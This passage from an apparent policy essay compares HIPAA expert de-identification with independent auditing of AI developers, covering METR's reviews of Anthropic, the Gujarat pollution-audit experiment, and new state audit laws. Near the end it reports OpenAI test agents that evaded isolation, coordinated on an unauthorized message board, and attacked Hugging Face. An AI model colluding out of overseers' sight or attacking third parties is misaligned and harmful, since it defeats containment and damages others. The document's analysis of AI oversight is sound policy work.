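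| What the public sees | Nothing, unless the covered entity chooses to publish | Redacted reports and reviews | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce the risk |
| Legal effect | The data leave the Privacy Rule | The rating exempts the model from no law | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act |

A hospital cannot use expert determination unless the expert finds that the risk is very small. METR has no such power over Anthropic. Its reviews of the August report came out on October 20 and November 5, more than three months after the July 15 cutoff for the models they covered. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. METR tests some models before release, but a poor result would not legally prevent the company from releasing the model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, can ask for an outside review of a risk report, but according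 to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report.

Anthropic publishes far more than HIPAA requires a hospital to publish. Outsiders can find weak claims in its reports, as METR did, and compare successive ratings. But METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, whereas officials can demand a HIPAA expert's whole analysis.

If Anthropic wrongly rates a risk as low, whatever laws apply to the model still apply. A HIPAA expert's error is worse in this respect, because patients lose the protection of the Privacy Rule as soon as the hospital releases the data.

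The law does not require Anthropic to stop when it cannot justify a rating. Mowshowitz quotes the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who criticized the latest Responsible Scaling Policy for dropping the company's promises to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under HIPAA, by contrast, if a hospital's expert cannot justify a determination, the data remain protected health information.

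## Who signs, who pays and who answers for a wrong certificate

Under HIPAA, the data holder chooses and pays the expert, and AI developers usually have the same power over their outside reviewers. An expert's refusal to approve a data set protects nobody if the data holder can ask someone else, and experts may hesitate to refuse if they could lose a client. Several states passed laws in 2026 on the independence of AI auditors. Under most of these laws, auditors vouch for a developer's procedures, whereas a HIPAA expert certifies that a risk is very small.

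### Oversight of HIPAA experts

The Privacy Rule does not require the expert to be independent. A hospital can hire a consultant or use a qualified employee. No agency licenses these experts or keeps a register of them, and nobody has to report an expert's refusal to certify.

A hospital that gets a refusal can therefore try another expert. Suppose a data set is borderline and each expert has a 30% chance of approving it. If the hospital asks up to three experts who judge independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The Office for Civil Rights could later demand the approving expert's analysis, but the regulation does not require that analysis to mention earlier refusals.

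Nobody knows how often hospitals do this. They also have reason to want a careful expert, because they could face bad publicity and an investigation if someone re-identifies a patient. How much the threat of an investigation influences them depends on how likely one is.

The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises HHS on health data, held hearings on de-identification in 2016. In February 2017 it recommended more guidance on how contracts and security measures can protect de-identified data and on how to manage the risk after release. It also recommended more research on re-identification. Experts still use HHS guidance from 2012.

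The Office for Civil Rights has announced more than a hundred settlements and penalties under HIPAA, but apparently none for a faulty expert determination. Experts may do good work, or the office may rarely learn of their mistakes, because it depends heavily on complaints and on organizations' own breach reports. Patients are unlikely to complain about a file they have never heard of, and a hospital does not have to report the theft of data it regards as de-identified.

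Even if officials found a mistake, the hospital might have a good defense. Read literally, the regulation requires a qualified expert to document a finding but does not require that finding to be correct, so a hospital that relied on an expert's honest mistake may have complied. HIPAA's fines also depend on fault, and the lowest fines apply to an organization that could not have discovered the violation with reasonable diligence.

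The regulator is even less likely to penalize the expert. An outside expert who handles identifiable records for a hospital is normally a business associate, and HHS can fine business associates for misusing the records or failing to secure them. But the de-identification standard sets no penalty for underestimating the risk of re-identification. The hospital could sue the expert for careless work unless their contract rules that out, but it would have to show a loss. The patients have no contract with the expert.

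### Dinerstein v. Google

Patients cannot sue under HIPAA for violations, so they need a claim under another law. In a federal case from Chicago, such a claim failed at the first step.

Matt Dinerstein was a patient at the University of Chicago's hospital in 2015. In 2017, the university and Google announced a project to predict medical events from patients' records, and the university gave Google records from 2009 to 2016. The university removed names and other direct identifiers but kept treatment dates and doctors' free-text notes. Google promised in a contract not to identify anyone.

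Dinerstein sued both organizations in 2019 on behalf of himself and other patients. He argued that the university had broken its privacy promises and that Google was unusually well placed to identify patients because it could compare treatment dates with other information it held, such as phone locations.

A district court dismissed the case in 2020. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in July 2023, ruling that Dinerstein lacked standing because he had not suffered the kind of concrete injury required to sue in federal court. He did not allege that Google had identified him or anyone else. The judges thought the risk that it would do so was speculative, and held that a broken promise was not by itself a concrete injury.

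The records did not meet Safe Harbor because they kept exact dates, and the ruling did not depend on whether any expert had judged the risk correctly. But its reasoning would probably also defeat a patient's challenge to an expert's certificate if no one had yet used the data to identify people. To get into court, the patient would have to show that someone had already identified them or was about to. That would be difficult if the company kept the identification secret, as the hypothetical Australian insurer would.

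The decision binds only federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and state courts can have looser rules about who may sue. Still, patients have little chance of correcting an overconfident expert, and the client is the main check on the expert unless officials ask for the analysis.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

There is good evidence from another field about what happens when clients choose and pay their auditors. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement on 473 plants over two years, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made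 four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

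Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining it. The plants' combined emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ), mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest threat from the regulator. Gujarat later adopted random assignment across the state.

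The experiment is strong evidence that a conflict of interest can corrupt an audit even when the auditor is measuring a physical quantity such as dust. A HIPAA expert has much more room for judgment, for example when deciding whether to estimate the chance of an attack at 0.2 or 0.5. Clients' wishes probably influence some of these decisions, although nobody has run a similar experiment on HIPAA experts.

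The four changes were introduced together, so the results do not show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve without the rechecks. Rechecks would also be harder for AI. An engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument, and a second tester can repeat a test of whether a model solves a particular task. But if an auditor concludes that a model probably has no hidden aims, nobody has a correct answer to check that conclusion against.

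### California's two laws

California enacted two connected bills in September 2026. The first, SB 813, sets up a way for the state to recognize auditors with proven expertise. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests and methods they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs, including for conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses.

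Developers do not have to hire an IVO. A developer that hires one can pay it "at reasonable market rates", but the IVO must not accept terms that make the payment depend on the result. The IVO must also reach its conclusions free of the developer's control.

The ban on results-based pay prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but an audit firm can still lose future business over a critical report. Suppose a firm makes $200,000 a year from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report gives the firm an even chance of losing the contract, the report costs it $500,000 on average, even though the fee for each audit doesn't depend on its findings.

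Rechecks, which California did not adopt, could offset this if the penalties were large enough. If officials rechecked 20% of audits and detected every false one among them, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 million for a false report to lose this firm money on average. Random assignment, which California also did not adopt, would remove the $500,000 incentive altogether, because the developer could not drop the firm.

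The companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must name the standards they use and explain any claims about the accuracy of their methods. The agency will publish this information and accept public complaints. It must also state that registration is not an endorsement.

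Several of the law's rules on independence are stricter than anything in HIPAA's de-identification standard:

- An auditor must not have a financial or other interest in the developer that would be likely to impair its objectivity. Reasonable fees do not count as such an interest by themselves.
- An auditor must not evaluate its own work.
- Nobody may look for a job with the developer, or accept one, while taking part in the audit.
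- A firm must not assign anyone who had a significant role in the subject of the audit as the developer's employee during the previous 12 months.

The ban on evaluating one's own work would rule out the usual HIPAA workflow, in which an expert alters the data and then certifies them. Combining those jobs makes sense because the expert who measured the risk knows which changes would reduce it. But an expert who has spent weeks on a file may be reluctant to conclude that it is still unsafe. A second expert could check the final version, at extra cost.

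An earlier version of AB 1405 would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets them start negotiating for one as soon as their part in the audit ends. An auditor who hopes for such a job may still avoid offending the developer.

The law treats licensed accountants differently. Those who follow their profession's standards automatically satisfy the law's rules on reports and independence. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about accountants. They have long experience of documenting evidence and resisting pressure from clients, but few have tested an AI model for dangerous abilities, though their professional standards require them to be competent for the work they accept.

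A registered auditor who breaks the rules can lose the registration after a chance to fix or contest the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the state's attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own. Neither law gives someone harmed by a model a new right to sue the auditor.

### How an audit affects a lawsuit

SB 813 began as a plan for private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify that AI models were safe enough. The legislature later reduced the protection an audit would give a developer in court, as the table shows.

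| Version of SB 813 | Effect when someone sues over harm caused by a model |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification protects the developer from liability |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the injured person shows otherwise |
| Enacted, September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The first version of SB 813 offered civil immunity, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A presumption later replaced the immunity, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

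Suppose a model gives a patient dangerous advice about a drug, and the patient sues the developer. Under the first version, the developer could have defeated the claim by showing that an approved organization had certified the model at the time. Under the second, the patient would have had to produce evidence to overcome the presumption. Under the enacted law, the developer can point to the audit as a sign of care, and the patient can reply that the audit did not cover medical advice.

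The enacted clause gives weight to having been audited under a recognized standard, whatever the audit found. An audit that found serious faults would therefore be relevant too, and it might count against a developer that ignored its findings.

HIPAA's legal reward is closer to the first version, since an expert's determination takes the data out of the Privacy Rule altogether. This makes certification attractive to companies, but it increases the pressure on the certifier and the harm a mistake can do. California's weaker reward limits the damage from a bad audit, but it may also leave developers with little reason to pay for a voluntary one.

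The lawmakers also narrowed what auditors examine. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes a late draft that would have created an "advanced safety standard" covering a system's safety, reliability, security and foreseeable risks. Another draft defined a covered audit as a check on whether a model met state law's minimum safety or security requirements. In the final text, a covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs in order to comply with state law.

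### Illinois, Connecticut and Virginia

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, unlike the similar frontier AI laws in California and New York. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, would require large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. From 2028, they would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they are complying. A large frontier developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

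The developer chooses the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can limit note-taking. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

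California's AB 1405 requires an auditor to give the report only to the developer. Publication in Illinois would let outsiders compare auditors and notice if one never finds anything wrong, but even state officials would get a redacted report.

Connecticut comes closest to requiring the kind of judgment a HIPAA expert makes. *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026) describes a pilot program that *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) has since enacted. From October 2027, the state's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to verify AI models. Each applicant lists the harms it will cover and proposes a definition of acceptable risk for each, with measurable targets. An approved IVO then verifies whether a model's safeguards are good enough to meet that level.

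The pilot provides for mistakes in ways that HIPAA does not. An IVO must have procedures to reassess a model after an important change, such as one to its training data or intended use, and to suspend the verification if necessary. The state can also withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the harm that the program was meant to prevent and this reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. A HIPAA expert faces no comparable consequence when a patient is re-identified.

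A developer can use the verification as evidence when a private person sues over injury or property damage within the program's scope, unless the developer acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required. The developer cannot use it against the attorney general or any other state agency. Unlike a wrong HIPAA determination, a wrong verification would therefore not stop the regulator from acting.

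The pilot runs until March 2031, but the department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. That may be long enough to learn whether companies want to take part, but it is probably too short to learn whether verified models cause less harm, especially if the harms are rare.

Virginia's governor approved HB 797 in April 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org*, 2026). The law directs a state commission to study the use of independent verification organizations (IVOs) to regulate AI (AI Frontiers, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*).

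### What the signature covers

The laws differ most in what the person who signs is vouching for:

| | HIPAA expert | Registered auditor in California | Auditor in Illinois | IVO in Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of identifying a patient is very small | The audit followed AB 1405 | The audit's results, including whether the developer complied with the law | The model's safeguards achieve an acceptable level of risk |
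| When a company needs it | To use this route for de-identifying data | When it buys a covered audit | Every year, if it is a large frontier developer | Never; the program is voluntary |
| Who sees the analysis | The data holder, and officials who ask | The developer | The state and the public, with redactions | The attorney general receives data and an annual report |

A statement that an audit followed the rules can be true even if the model is dangerous. Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release any model that solves fewer than 90% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer documents that its new model solves 85%, then releases it. An auditor in Illinois could truthfully report that the developer followed its framework, even if another expert thought 85% was far too high.

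AB 1405 requires auditors to sign a statement and also to describe each fault they find, suggest remedies where appropriate and disclose any important gaps in their access. Companies might still present the signature as proof of safety, and a reader who sees only the signature would miss the rest of the report.

An audit of procedures can still reveal serious problems, such as the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters. Auditors are also more likely to agree on whether a filter is running than on whether a risk is low.

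Liability also pushes auditors toward narrow claims. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a US government report on AI accountability, discusses whether auditors could be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance. One commenter suggested that AI audits should therefore stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. For example, an auditor can answer yes or no when asked whether the developer ran the tests it promised, but would need a threshold and a way to measure the risk before answering whether the remaining risk is very small.

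If a law punished auditors heavily for every wrong judgment about risk, few people might be willing to judge risk at all. HIPAA experts may be willing to sign a broad claim partly because they are so unlikely to be held responsible if it is wrong.

### Dependence without a fee

An evaluator that takes no payment from a developer can still depend on it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the terms of their work.

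METR charged no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It needed the credits because it had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to analyze and so left much of the work to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that these agents came from the same family of models as some of the attackers.

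OpenAI also decided what METR could investigate. It limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13 and excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report apart from the general terms of the work. For example, METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 word-for-word quotations in the public version.

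METR does not appear to have softened its findings for OpenAI. It reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI twice invited the team back to answer questions and fill gaps METR had pointed out in the data. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

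METR wrote with unusual frankness that it relies on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in the future. It said these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its main conclusions. No rule about fees would remove this pressure, because OpenAI did not have to let anyone in.

The credits may matter less than the access. Even if METR had raised $400,000 to buy the credits for its six-day visit, it would still have depended on OpenAI for the transcripts. But many evaluators could not raise that much. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that assessors are often small and can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

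Evaluators have tried to write their own rules through AEF-1, a standard on the independence of outside evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard leaves large gaps. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard cannot stop a developer from influencing a current evaluation by promising future access.

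AB 1405 would close some of these gaps for covered audits by restricting job offers during an audit and the use of recent employees, but it does not address future access. The Illinois law does more about access because developers that must undergo an audit every year cannot avoid one by refusing access, though they can still replace an auditor they dislike.

### Whether standards would be premature

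Critics of compulsory audits in the AI industry argue that it is too early to set standards for them. They say that tests quickly become outdated, that experts disagree about how to interpret the results, and that a fixed standard could make companies spend money on checks that do not reduce risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which reflects what leading developers prefer, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", with the developer choosing their timing and depth according to the model and the risk.

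The objection is partly right, because experts on dangerous capabilities still lack generally accepted methods. A legal standard written today could give a weak method official status, and companies might then resist a better one. Both California laws make some allowance for this by taking effect gradually. SB 813 also requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, and AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognized industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

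The objection is much weaker against rules on who chooses auditors, who pays them and what they must disclose. Gujarat's regulator already had a standard for particles in the air, and the audits failed anyway because of the auditors' incentives. Better tests for AI models would not fix those incentives, and lawmakers do not need to wait for better tests before addressing them.

Some supporters of IVOs argue, according to AI Frontiers, that lawmakers understand frontier AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules cannot keep up, so the government should license private organizations that compete to write better standards. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire such organizations. The weakness, as AI Frontiers points out, is that developers would typically select and pay their own IVOs. An IVO could then win customers by being strict enough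 to look credible but lenient enough to approve their products.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, supports neither delaying audits nor requiring them regardless of their design. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". It gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which required audits but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. This only partly answers the industry's objection. The example suggests that a hasty law can do little good, but also that the remedy is to choose better what to audit.

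The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to both develop standards and protect independence. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Participating developers would fund the system through fees. The proposal compares AI with cars, aircraft, drugs and company accounts, where the public does not have to rely on a company's own word.

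Neutral assignment and shared funding resemble two of the changes in Gujarat. But Gujarat's factories had to undergo audits, whereas developers could choose whether to pay the clearinghouse's fees. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out, unless customers or the law gave it a strong reason to join. Random assignment would also be harder with only a few qualified auditors, some of whom might have worked for the developer or its competitors.

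Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raised a similar concern, criticizing what the article's headline calls a "giant loophole" in a White House agreement on AI and asking, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs an assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance services, so stricter accreditation could bring the firm business. The question is still fair, since nobody accredits HIPAA experts either.

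An article in AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that approved a reckless developer could lose its own money, while an auditor would mainly risk its reputation. The insurer therefore has a reason to hire strict assessors and charge more for weak safeguards.

Insurance works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. An insurer, like an expert, has little past experience from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Its losses also stop at the policy limit, so with a limit of $1 billion it would lose the same amount whether an accident cost $2 billion or $200 billion. The insurer would also pay only if a court held the developer responsible, so it would have little reason to worry about harms that nobody could trace to the model.
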